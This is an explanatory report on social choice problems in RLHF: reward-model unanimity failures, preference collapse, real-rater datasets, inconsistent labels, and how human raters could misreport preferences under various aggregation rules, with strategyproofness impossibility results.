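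Unanimity is the rule that a reward model should never score a response above one that every rater prefers to it. A Bradley–Terry fit obeys this rule if each response can receive any reward, but a real reward model can break it because it has to score all responses with one set of parameters. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) for reward models that are linear in fixed features, which multiply each measured feature of a response by a weight and add the results.

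Suppose the features are length, in hundreds of words, and the number of sources cited. Of 100 raters, 80 prefer longer responses and 20 prefer shorter ones. Between two responses of the same length, everyone prefers the one with more sources. All 100 compare every pair of these responses:

| Response | Length | Sources | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 0 | 0.59 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
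| Y | 2 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Z | 6 | 10 | 2.26 |

Every rater prefers X to W, but the fitted model scores X lower. Its weights are 0.59 for each hundred words and −0.13 for each source. The length weight alone would predict that Z beats W 95% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. Z has by far the most sources, so a negative weight on sources brings that prediction down to 84%. The improvement on Z's three comparisons outweighs the error on X and W.

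Adding raters with the same preferences would not change the result, and neither would switching to another standard loss function. Halpern and colleagues explain that the theorem covers a wide class of convex losses, including logistic and hinge loss, and that for any such loss, some set of responses and raters produces the failure. They also cite a later proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that covers richer kinds of reward model.

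In this example, a model that gave less credit for each extra hundred words could rank all four responses correctly. Developers often train the features along with the weights, so a large network has more freedom than the linear model. The theorem shows that a good overall fit does not guarantee unanimity, but it does not establish how often real reward models violate unanimity.

Ge and colleagues propose an alternative, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which chooses a ranking directly instead of minimising a loss. It considers only rankings that some set of feature weights can produce and that agree with every unanimous preference. If each rater's preferences are linear in the features, every rater's ranking meets both conditions, so at least one such ranking exists. First place goes to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that at least one of these rankings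 puts first. The rule then fills second place in the same way, and so on.

In the example, Z wins three majority contests, Y two, X one and W none. Weights of 1 for length and 0.1 for sources produce the ranking Z, Y, X, W, so the rule returns that ranking, which now places X above W. The 20 raters who like short responses have no influence on how responses of different lengths are ranked, because the rule treats an 80 to 20 majority like a unanimous one. The rule also doesn't determine the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which RLHF needs to train a policy.

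### From a small majority to near-certainty

Even a reward model that predicts every choice correctly can produce a very lopsided policy. Suppose raters choose A over B with probability p. The fitted reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)), and the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A against B by

(p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

The next table shows how often the policy gives A:

| Drift price β | 51% choose A, starting model gives A 50% | 51% choose A, starting model gives A 10% | 60% choose A, starting model gives A 50% | 60% choose A, starting model gives A 10% |
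|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 14% | 98% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The policy matches raters' choices only when β is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B. With a small β, the policy gives the majority's answer almost every time, even if the majority is narrow. A large β keeps the policy close to the starting model, so A can appear in just 14% of answers when 60% of raters prefer it, if the starting model rarely produced it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces this bias to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse. Better labels or a more accurate reward model would not help, because the reward gap in these examples is already correct.

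The proposed remedy is preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for variety. Maximising the average of r(y) − log π(y) gives a policy with π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), whatever the starting model was. If there are only two possible responses, the policy produces each one exactly as often as raters choose it. However, a language model can write an enormous number of poor responses, and without the KL penalty the policy would give each of them some probability. The paper also develops a conditional version of preference matching.

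With three or more responses, the policy matches the Bradley–Terry model, which may not match the raters' preferences. In the 60/40 example with one wording of each response, preference matching gives the same policy as RLHF with a drift penalty of 1 and equal starting probabilities. That policy still produces B more often than A, and it produces C 11% of the time although no rater ranks C first.

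Whether collapse onto the majority's answer is a failure depends on the aim. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and everyone cares equally, a policy that always gives A pleases a random user 60% of the time. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and B otherwise pleases a random user only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The second policy has lower social welfare, but it gives users who prefer B the answer they want 40% of the time.

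## What have studies with real raters shown?

Most of the experiments described so far used simulated raters, and nearly all the theory assumes that raters have preferences to report. Studies with real people test that assumption and show how much people disagree. They have also revealed that raters can choose only among the responses developers show them, a problem that no way of combining votes can fix.

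### One model for 1,500 people

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They designed two of their samples to match the American and British censuses on age, ethnicity and gender. Each participant answered a survey and then held about six conversations on topics of their own choosing. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message of each conversation. The participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100, and continued with the top-scoring model. A pseudonymous ID links each score to the participant's survey.

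On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average, with little spread. Their ratings of how important it is for a model to be aligned with their values varied far more, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings.

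They then had small samples of raters pick one model for everybody and measured how well it suited the rest of the population. Samples of 10 or 20 people were more likely than samples of 100 to pick a poor model. In the American data, all-male samples chose models that were worse for the population than those chosen by representative samples. Samples of 100 white participants chose models that gave the population slightly higher average welfare but were worse for people who were not white.

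Participants ranked even the best American choice first only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three randomly drawn rivals. It could still be a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority would prefer it to each rival in a one-to-one comparison. If the three rivals were equally good and choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, a 45% share of first places would correspond to beating each rival about 71% of the time.

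### When the responses are too alike

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Meta, found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that PRISM's answers from 21 models offered a narrower choice than that number suggests. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. One was a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had selected the other three to cover both ends and the middle of a known difference in values.

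The analysis used two prominent dimensions from international values surveys. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People in every country varied widely on both, but the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, and only 41% of people's scores fell within the range that the models covered.

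Drawing more samples did little to help. Only 15% of sets of four responses from the same model included at least one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included at least one that expressed security-minded values. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably broaden the range of values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four responses together "that represent diverse values". This raised the shares to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named none of the values.

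To test the consequences, they trained Llama models to favour each of the four poles in turn, using PRISM's prompts. Models trained on ordinary responses, whether from one model or from PRISM's original 21, beat the untrained models barely more often than chance. Models trained on the deliberately varied responses won around 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so this part of the work shows what models can learn from a given set of responses, not how satisfied people would be.

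Deliberately varying the responses creates dependent pairs. Gölz and colleagues found that, for such pairs, RLHF's distortion is unbounded in the worst case when drift is limited. But without variety, there may be no response that expresses what a group wants, and its raters then cannot report that preference.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied responses to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of real people's choices. They compare it with PRISM and with the Anthropic data on helpfulness and harmlessness:

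| | Anthropic data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Labels linked to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

The Community Alignment dataset is well suited to clustering, pairwise calibration and testing strategyproof rules. Raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. The full set of raters is not a representative sample, but it includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

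### Training on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' feedback. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The responses came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

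Raters gave different scores to the same response about 85% of the time, counting even the difference between "agree" and "strongly agree". Demographic groups differed less than the headline figures suggest. According to the abstract, men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. The extended version shows that these percentages are changes in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, odds 18% lower would mean that about 45% of men agreed. If half of white participants agreed that a response was emotionally aware, odds 44% higher would mean that about 59% of Black participants agreed. Raters within each group also disagreed often. On a reliability measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, toxicity ratings scored between 0.33 and 0.44.

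Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The next table shows how much each choice changed them, averaged across the models:

| Choice in training | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO instead of group relative policy optimization | 0.139 | 0.055 |
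| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 | Not tested |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | 0.044 | Not tested |
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 | No clear effect |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | No clear effect | 0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | No clear effect | 0.046 |

For toxicity, the training algorithm mattered most and the raters' gender least. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the algorithm. DPO cut toxicity by 0.243 when the model was trained on toxicity ratings alone, compared with 0.159 when the same model was trained on both qualities.

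Ali and colleagues compared five ways to handle disagreement among raters, which is the part of their study most relevant to the methods in this report. Relative to no fine-tuning, keeping every rating cut toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and picking one rating at random by 0.146. Training only on responses where all raters agreed cut it by 0.039, but this also left much less data. They conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that discarding it weakens training.

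The strong result for averaging complicates that explanation. An average also reduces several ratings to one number, yet it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average preserves how far the raters leaned. With about three raters and five possible ratings per response, the vote must also have produced many ties, which Ali and colleagues broke at random. That would explain why voting did little better than picking one rating at random.

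The result for rating scales also calls for caution, because no rater used a two-point scale. Ali and colleagues converted five-point ratings to two points and dropped the neutral ones, so the experiment measured the harm done by discarding detail from ratings already collected. People who saw only two options might have answered differently.

A larger difficulty is that GPT-4o-mini scored every model by the same standard. The models trained on feedback from Black and from conservative raters scored lower on emotional awareness as GPT-4o-mini judged it, but they could have suited Black or conservative users better. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time, which does not show whether different groups would give different scores. The study therefore shows that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not which groups benefited.

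It did not test max-min training, Nash learning or any other method designed for conflicting groups. Evidence tied to an identifiable population is scarce across the field. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) collected 70 works on pluralism and neighbouring topics, and only 29 of them specified both a pluralistic aim and a real human population to judge it against.

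### Labels without a settled preference behind them

All these methods, including those that protect minorities, treat a label as evidence of what someone wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labels often aren't evidence of this. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

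Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a participant scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person rated a chatbot's standard reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up at the time. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, and sorting the cases took a good deal of interpretation. Some of the gaps may also arise because participants scored opening replies next to other models' replies, and an ordinary greeting may look worse beside a better one.

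They also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls. But this analysis covered only three such pairs, so the percentage could easily change with others.

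Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They split the raters in half by an inconsistency score, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and took a majority vote on whether its harm exceeded 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The appendix does not explain how 17 prompts become 18.6%. Five-rater votes also vary by chance. If 55% of raters consider a prompt harmful, five drawn at random will reach the opposite verdict about 41% of the time.

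The inconsistency score is open to question. It divides the variance of a rater's scores across different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of that person's scores, so it does not measure whether people repeat their answers. If one rater gives every prompt about weapons a 95, while another gives 20 to a history question and 90 to a request for instructions, the second rater may get the worse score merely for telling the prompts apart.

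The more consistent half of the raters rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.2 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent labels push verdicts towards leniency. But removing inconsistent raters could also exclude people who draw finer distinctions or sincerely hold more permissive views. They leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Telling disagreement from noise

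In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank argue that datasets should preserve differences between people as a value in itself ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself), rather than treat every disagreement as an error. They cite an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement and mistakes accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. They want developers to publish each rater's labels instead of a single label for each example. Where a system must give one answer, they suggest recording the dissent, as courts do.

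The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues are mainly concerned with one person giving different answers to the same question. Both can occur in the same dataset, and Ghafouri and colleagues propose tests that help to separate them:

| What happens | Likely explanation | Sensible response |
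|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree, but each repeats the same answer later | Stable disagreement | Keep the labels and choose how to combine them |
| A rater's answer changes when the item is repeated | No settled preference, or inattention | Give the label less weight |
| A rater's answer changes with the wording or order | A preference made up from cues | Redesign the question |
| Raters are consistent but understand "helpful" differently | Different questions in raters' minds | Clarify the criterion |

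Asking raters to label the same item again cannot reveal the problem in the last row, since those raters would pass every consistency test. To find it, developers would have to interview raters or compare how groups use the criterion across many items. Having ten people label the same prompt also does not replace having the same person label it more than once.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items to test raters' reliability would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling task. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items to judge one person's reliability, which is practical for professional raters who label thousands of items. At a 5% rate, someone who made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, would repeat only three or four. Developers could still estimate how stable the answers are across the whole pool, but they couldn't reliably decide which individuals to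 exclude.

### What laboratories have disclosed

Community Alignment is a substantial effort by a major developer to collect feedback from several countries. Zhang and colleagues offer it as a resource for research into pluralism. Their training experiments tested what models could learn from the data, and they say they do not advocate deploying models optimised for only one set of values.

Anthropic's 2023 report *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a project in which the public helped to shape the written principles used to train a language model, instead of comparing responses. This gave people a say in what the model should value, but it didn't involve any of the methods described here for combining conflicting labels. Kirk and colleagues cite the report alongside other work based on community assemblies.

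Neither project shows that a company has deployed an assistant trained with max-min, Nash learning or a similar rule, but outsiders can't rule it out. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that, after 2022, the developers of major models almost stopped reporting who their raters were or how they trained them. A laboratory could give some groups more weight, or exclude raters it considered unreliable, without outsiders being able to tell.

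## How can raters gain by misreporting, and can any method prevent it?

In the earlier 60/40 example, 60 raters rank response A first, B second and C third, yet ordinary RLHF gives B the highest reward because all 100 raters place B above C. If the 60 knew this, some of them could claim to prefer C to B in order to lower B's reward. The methods described so far treat such claims as honest. Under almost all of them, raters can sometimes gain by lying, and a theorem from the 1970s explains why no formula can prevent this without a serious drawback.

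### What strategyproof means

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the term for preference training. Each of k raters has a true reward function and receives a fixed list of pairs to compare. An honest rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards. A dishonest rater picks a different reward function and chooses as a person with those rewards would. The rater's utility is the average true reward of the responses that the finished policy produces. A method is strategyproof if

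utility from honest labels ≥ utility from false labels

for every rater, every false reward function and every set of labels that the other raters might supply. It is ε-strategyproof if lying may pay, but never by more than ε.

Both sides of the inequality are averages over the randomness in the rater's choices. Kleine Buening and colleagues chose this deliberately, because under a definition based on single labels, a rater who noticed and corrected a mistake would count as a manipulator.

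Researchers who train neural networks to run auctions call the largest possible gain from lying "regret", and they train the networks to keep it small. To measure it, they have to search for the best lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that a weak search finds only lies that gain little, so a mechanism can look nearly strategyproof when a better search would find a larger gain. The same caution applies to any claim that a training method is approximately strategyproof because its designers tried some lies and none helped.

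Strategyproofness prevents a rater from getting a policy that suits them better by lying, but it does not protect against a saboteur who wants the policy to fail. For example, a method that always follows one fixed rater is strategyproof, since nobody can gain by lying, but if that rater truthfully reports a preference for harmful answers, the policy will give them. Poisoning therefore needs separate treatment. Strategyproofness also covers only one rater lying at a time, so a group may still gain by lying together.

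### Burying a rival under Borda

Suppose that 21 of the 60 who like A best report the order A, C, B. Under the Borda count, each of them takes one point from B and gives it to C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| 21 raters put B last | 120 | 119 | 61 |

A wins, and all 60 get their favourite. In pairwise comparisons, the 21 only have to choose C over B, and they can answer everything else honestly.

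Misreporting also shifts the trained policy in the liars' favor. If the starting model gives the three responses equal probability and the drift penalty β is 0.1, training on honest labels gives a policy that produces A about 4% of the time. With 21 false reports, it produces A 54% of the time. If all 60 raters lie, A's share rises to 93%, but C, the response they like least, appears in 6% of answers because they raised its score with their false labels.

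The example needs a coalition because one rater can't close a gap of 20 points. But strategyproofness has to hold whatever the others report. Suppose 20 raters have already put B last, so A and B tie at 120. The next rater who puts B last breaks the tie in A's favour and gains by it, so Borda is not strategyproof for single raters either.

The other 40 raters have no good reply. They already put B first and A last, so they cannot widen the gap any further.

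### Pretending to dislike what others want

Averaging the raters' rewards avoids Borda's dependence on losing responses, but it gives raters a reason to misreport in a different way. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested two methods from the earlier sections, the welfare-maximising method of Zhong and colleagues and MaxMin-RLHF. They assumed that each rater supplies enough data for the method to learn the reported rewards exactly, so the failures they found do not come from estimation error.

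Their example for average welfare has two raters and two features. Suppose the features are sources and plain wording. Ana cares only about sources, and Ben only about plain wording. Response A scores 0.5 on both. Response B scores 0.75 on sources and 0 on plain wording.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average | 0.5 | 0.375 |
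| Ana's value if she claims to dislike plain wording | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average with Ana's false report | 0.25 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the policy gives A. If Ana, who has no real opinion about plain wording, claims to dislike it as much as she likes sources, she cancels Ben's preference for it and the policy gives B. Her true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0, and the true average falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

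With only two responses, as here, a plain majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the one you like less can never help you. Ana can gain because this method also uses the strength of her reported preferences. Requiring everyone to report on the same scale does not stop her. If each rater's pair of feature weights must have length 1, her false weights shrink from 1 and −1 to about 0.71 and −0.71, and B still has the higher total, 0.53 to 0.50.

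### How much damage one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can reduce the average almost to zero by falsely claiming to care about a feature that nobody values. A misreport that moves the average by a quarter might be tolerable.

Suppose there are 101 raters, and the method accepts any set of feature weights up to length 100. A hundred raters put a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on everything else. The last rater puts a weight of 1 on jokes, and nobody cares about headings.

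| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0 |
| Jokes | 0 | 0.1 |
| Headings | 0 | 0.995 |
| True total value | 99 | 0.1 |
| Reported total if the last rater puts 100 on headings | 99 | 99.5 |

The false report makes B win by half a point. The liar gains 0.1, and the other hundred raters lose all the welfare they had. Reducing the jokes in B can make the remaining welfare arbitrarily small, and the lie still works.

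The last rater can make this report in ordinary comparisons by always choosing the response with more headings. Under the Bradley–Terry model, perfect consistency implies a very large reward gap, so the fit raises the weight on headings to the limit. An honest rater with a weight of 1 on accuracy would choose a response like A over one with no accuracy only about 73% of the time, and the fit gives that rater a small weight.

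The example depends on the hundred honest raters using only a hundredth of the permitted scale. If all reports had to have the same length, they would outvote the liar by about a hundred to one. The result is therefore a strong argument for limiting the size of each rater's report, but a weaker one against averaging itself. Ana's lie still works under this limit, so a common scale reduces the damage from lying but doesn't make honesty the best strategy.

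### Looking worse off under max-min

A max-min policy raises the utility of whoever is worst off, so raters have a reason to appear worse off than they are. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, Ana again cares only about sources, but Ben now gives half his weight to sources and half to plain wording. He values A at 0.5 and B at 0.375. If both report honestly, the policy chooses A, which gives each of them 0.5. If Ana makes the same false report as before, A appears to give her nothing, and the published proof concludes that the policy switches to B.

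That comparison covers only policies that always choose the same option. A policy that can randomise would do better on the reported values by giving B four times in seven. Ana would then get 0.64 instead of 0.75, so she would still gain by misreporting.

Even a small group can change the result substantially by misreporting. In the earlier 95/5 example, the majority values A at 0.8 and B at 0.6, and the minority values A at 0.65 and B at 0.9. Suppose the minority reports 0 for A. If A's probability is q, the majority appears to get 0.6 + 0.2q and the minority appears to get 0.9 − 0.9q. These are equal when q is 3/11, so A's share falls from two thirds to 27%.

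| Reports | How often the policy gives A | Majority's true utility | Minority's true utility | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 67% | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 |
| Minority reports 0 for A | 27% | 0.655 | 0.832 | 0.663 |
| Minority reports 0 for A and 0.6 for B | 0% | 0.600 | 0.900 | 0.615 |
| Minority reports 0 for A, majority reports 0 for B | 53% | 0.706 | 0.768 | 0.709 |

In the third row, the minority understates the value of its favourite as well. It then seems to be the worse-off group under every policy, so max-min chooses B every time. In the last row, the majority also misreports and recovers most of what it lost, though the minority still does better than if both groups had reported honestly.

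A population-weighted average resists all of this if it limits reports to the range from 0 to 1. Even if the minority reports 0 for A and 1 for B, A's total is 0.76 and B's is 0.62, so the policy still always gives A. A group with 5% of the weight can shift the comparison by at most 0.05 in either direction. Max-min has no such limit because it ignores the weights. This protects small groups by letting 5% of raters block a bad outcome, but it also lets them block a good one by reporting it as bad.

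It also gives individuals in small groups unusual power. Suppose the minority is five people out of a hundred, and its reward for each response is the average of their reports. If one of the five reports 0 for A, the group's value for A drops from 0.65 to 0.52. The policy then gives A 52% of the time instead of 67%.

Which lie helps a group depends on where developers set each group's zero, and raters may not know where that is. If developers set every group's least favourite response to zero, the majority appears to get 0.2q and the minority 0.25(1 − q), and honest reports lead to A 56% of the time. If the minority exaggerates its gap to 0.9, it now looks well off whenever it gets B, and A's share rises to 82%. The minority would do better to claim that it hardly cares, because reporting a gap of 0.05 lowers A's share to 20%.

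### Exaggerating without a single false label

The lies described so far reverse some preferences or distort their relative strength. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a rater in pooled RLHF can gain just by overstating the strength of every preference.

One paper studies a model that faces the same mix of pairs in use as in training and picks one response from each pair with the fitted Bradley–Terry probability. It assumes that every rater's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. The paper proves that such a model gives each person the same average utility as a lottery that, for each pair, randomly draws one of the raters who might have labelled it and copies that rater's choice, including any mistakes. If every rater has the same chance of labelling every pair, each rater's labels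 contribute separately to the result, so the benefit of exaggerating does not depend on what anyone else reports.

Suppose 60 raters value response Y over Z by 0.5, and 40 value Z over Y by 3. Honest raters in the larger group choose Y 62% of the time, and those in the smaller group choose it 5% of the time. The model learns to give Y 39% of the time. If one rater from the larger group starts choosing Y every time, Y's share rises by 0.4 percentage points, a small but certain gain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a stronger report always beats a weaker one, so no report is the best.

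If everyone exaggerates, Y's share rises to 60%, even though Z has the higher average value, by 0.9, because the smaller group cares much more. Honest raters make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes reveal how much they care. Exaggeration removes the mistakes, so this information is lost.

With 100 raters and one pair, no rater can gain more than about 0.003 by exaggerating, however strong their preference, so by that measure the method is very nearly strategyproof. But this bound does not limit the combined effect when everyone exaggerates. The small gains all point the same way for each person, and together they change a fifth of the model's answers.

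It is debatable whether a rater who exaggerates by always picking the response they truly prefer is lying. None of their answers is false, and developers usually ask raters to be careful and consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues' definition still counts this as misreporting, because the labels follow a reward function with larger gaps between responses than the rater's true one. No check on the labels could distinguish an exaggerator from a very attentive rater.

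### Why the same labels can be safe or unsafe

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider raters who never make mistakes, so that labels show only the direction of a preference. Raters then cannot exaggerate, and the paper proves that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof. This seems to contradict the Borda example, where raters also made no mistakes but could still gain by lying.

Whether a rater gains by lying depends on how developers use the rewards. A Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each response's total wins. When a rater who prefers A to B and B to C falsely chooses C over B, the lie moves wins from B to C and leaves A's total unchanged. If the model chooses between random pairs of responses with the fitted probabilities, the rater sees more of C and less of B, which is worse for them. In ordinary RLHF, however, developers then train a policy that favours the response with the highest reward.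 Lowering B's reward shifts B's share of the answers to A, so the rater gains.

The strategyproof version, in which the model copies random raters, gives the minority's answer in proportion to the minority's share of raters and ignores how strongly raters feel.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in 1975, independently proved that, for a large class of rules, only a dictatorship ensures that no rater can ever gain by lying. The class includes every rule that picks one response from the raters' reported rankings without using chance, provided that raters may hold any ranking and at least three responses can win. In a dictatorship, one fixed rater's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

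A proof for two raters, again called Ana and Ben, conveys the idea. Each ranking Ana could report leaves Ben a menu of responses that he can make win by changing his own report. A strategyproof rule must give Ben his favourite from that menu, since otherwise he would lie to get it. One can also show that the menu depends only on Ana's first choice and always contains it, and that a response both raters rank first must win.

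Suppose that Ana's first choice is X and that she prefers Z to Y. Ben ranks Z first and Y second, but his menu contains only X and Y, so he gets Y. If Ana had claimed that Z was her favourite, both reports would have put Z first and Z would have won, which she prefers. She gains by lying, so a manipulation-proof method cannot produce such a menu. Each menu must contain either Ana's first choice alone or every possible winner.

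The same rule cannot produce both kinds of menu either. Suppose naming X leaves Ben no choice, while naming Y lets him choose any option. If Ana likes Y best and X second, and Ben would pick Z, she does better by naming X. So either Ben never has a choice, which makes Ana the dictator, or he can always choose any option, which makes him the dictator.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the menu idea also applies to alignment. A method is strategyproof exactly when each rater faces a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on the other raters' reports, and the method always delivers the rater's favourite from that menu. A rater cannot change the menu by lying, but can gain by lying when an honest report would not deliver their favourite from it.

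Letting a rule use chance widens the options only slightly. Gibbard later proved that a strategyproof rule that turns rankings into lotteries must be a mixture of two types. In a unilateral rule, only one rater's report affects the outcome. In a duple rule, only two fixed responses can win, as in a majority vote between two responses that the developers drew at random beforehand. Random dictatorship is a mixture of unilateral rules. Nobody has fully described the strategyproof rules that can also use the strength of preferences, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call a long-standing open problem.

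### What honesty can cost

A dictatorship might still produce good results if the dictator has ordinary tastes. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, a strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 raters.

The proof turns any training method into a voting rule. Suppose some strategyproof method without randomness always exceeded 1/k of the best welfare by a fixed margin. In an election with k voters and at least four candidates, each candidate is treated as a response with its own feature. Each voter's ranking is converted into rewards: 1 for the first choice, 1 − δ for the second, where δ is tiny, and amounts close to zero for the rest, in ranked order. The training method is run on these rewards, and the response it picks wins the election.

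The resulting voting rule must be strategyproof, because if a voter could gain by lying about a ranking, a rater could gain by lying about rewards. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then leaves two possibilities, and the method fails in both.

Suppose the rule has a dictator who ranks X first and Y second, while the other k − 1 voters rank Y first and X last. The rule elects X, which is worth 1 to the dictator and nothing to the others. Y would have been worth almost 1 to the dictator and 1 to each of the others, a total of nearly k. The rule therefore achieves about 1/k of the best possible welfare.

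If at most two responses can ever win, all the voters might rank two other responses at the top. The winner would then be worth almost nothing to any of them, and the method would do even worse than 1/k.

Either way, the method cannot guarantee more than 1/k. More data would not help, because the proof assumes that the method knows the reported rewards exactly. If every rater's favourite is worth 1 and nothing is worth less than 0, following a single rater guarantees 1/k, so no strategyproof method without randomness does better than that in the worst case.

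Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the bound to methods that use chance, but this part of their proof is less secure. It treats the mixtures in Gibbard's theorem as mixtures of dictatorships and duple rules, while the theorem also allows other unilateral rules. For example, a rule that picks a rater and tosses a coin between that rater's top two responses is strategyproof, because the rater can do no better than name their real top two. The proof relies on a case where all raters have different favourites but share a second choice, and in that case this rule would achieve about half the best possible welfare. The rule would fail if the shared response came third instead, so the bound may well hold, but the proof does not establish it.

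### What the worst case assumes

The bound describes the worst possible population. In the decisive example, the dictator's favourite response is worthless to every other rater, while a response that everyone else loves is almost as good for the dictator. Real disagreements are often milder. In the 95/5 example, always following a majority rater gives the best possible average, 0.7925, and always following a minority rater gives 0.615, or 78% of that. A rule that followed only one rater would waste information, but in this example it would lose at most about 22% of the welfare, far less than 99%.

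The theorem also assumes that raters may hold any ranking. Where developers can assume more about preferences, other rules become possible, including rules based on medians. The theorem's standard for preventing manipulation is also strict, because no rater may gain even trivially from lying, including one who knows exactly what everyone else has reported. ε-strategyproofness relaxes this standard by allowing small gains. In practice, raters usually see two responses and none of anyone else's answers, which raises the question of whether they know enough to gain from lying.

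### Do raters know enough to lie well?

A lie that helps a rater in one situation can hurt them in another. Suppose a rater ranks A, B, C, and the other 80 raters have given A 40 points and B and C 100 each. If the rater reports honestly, B beats C by 101 to 100. Reporting A, C, B instead makes C, the rater's last choice, win by the same margin. Ranking B last is only a good idea if C has no chance of winning.

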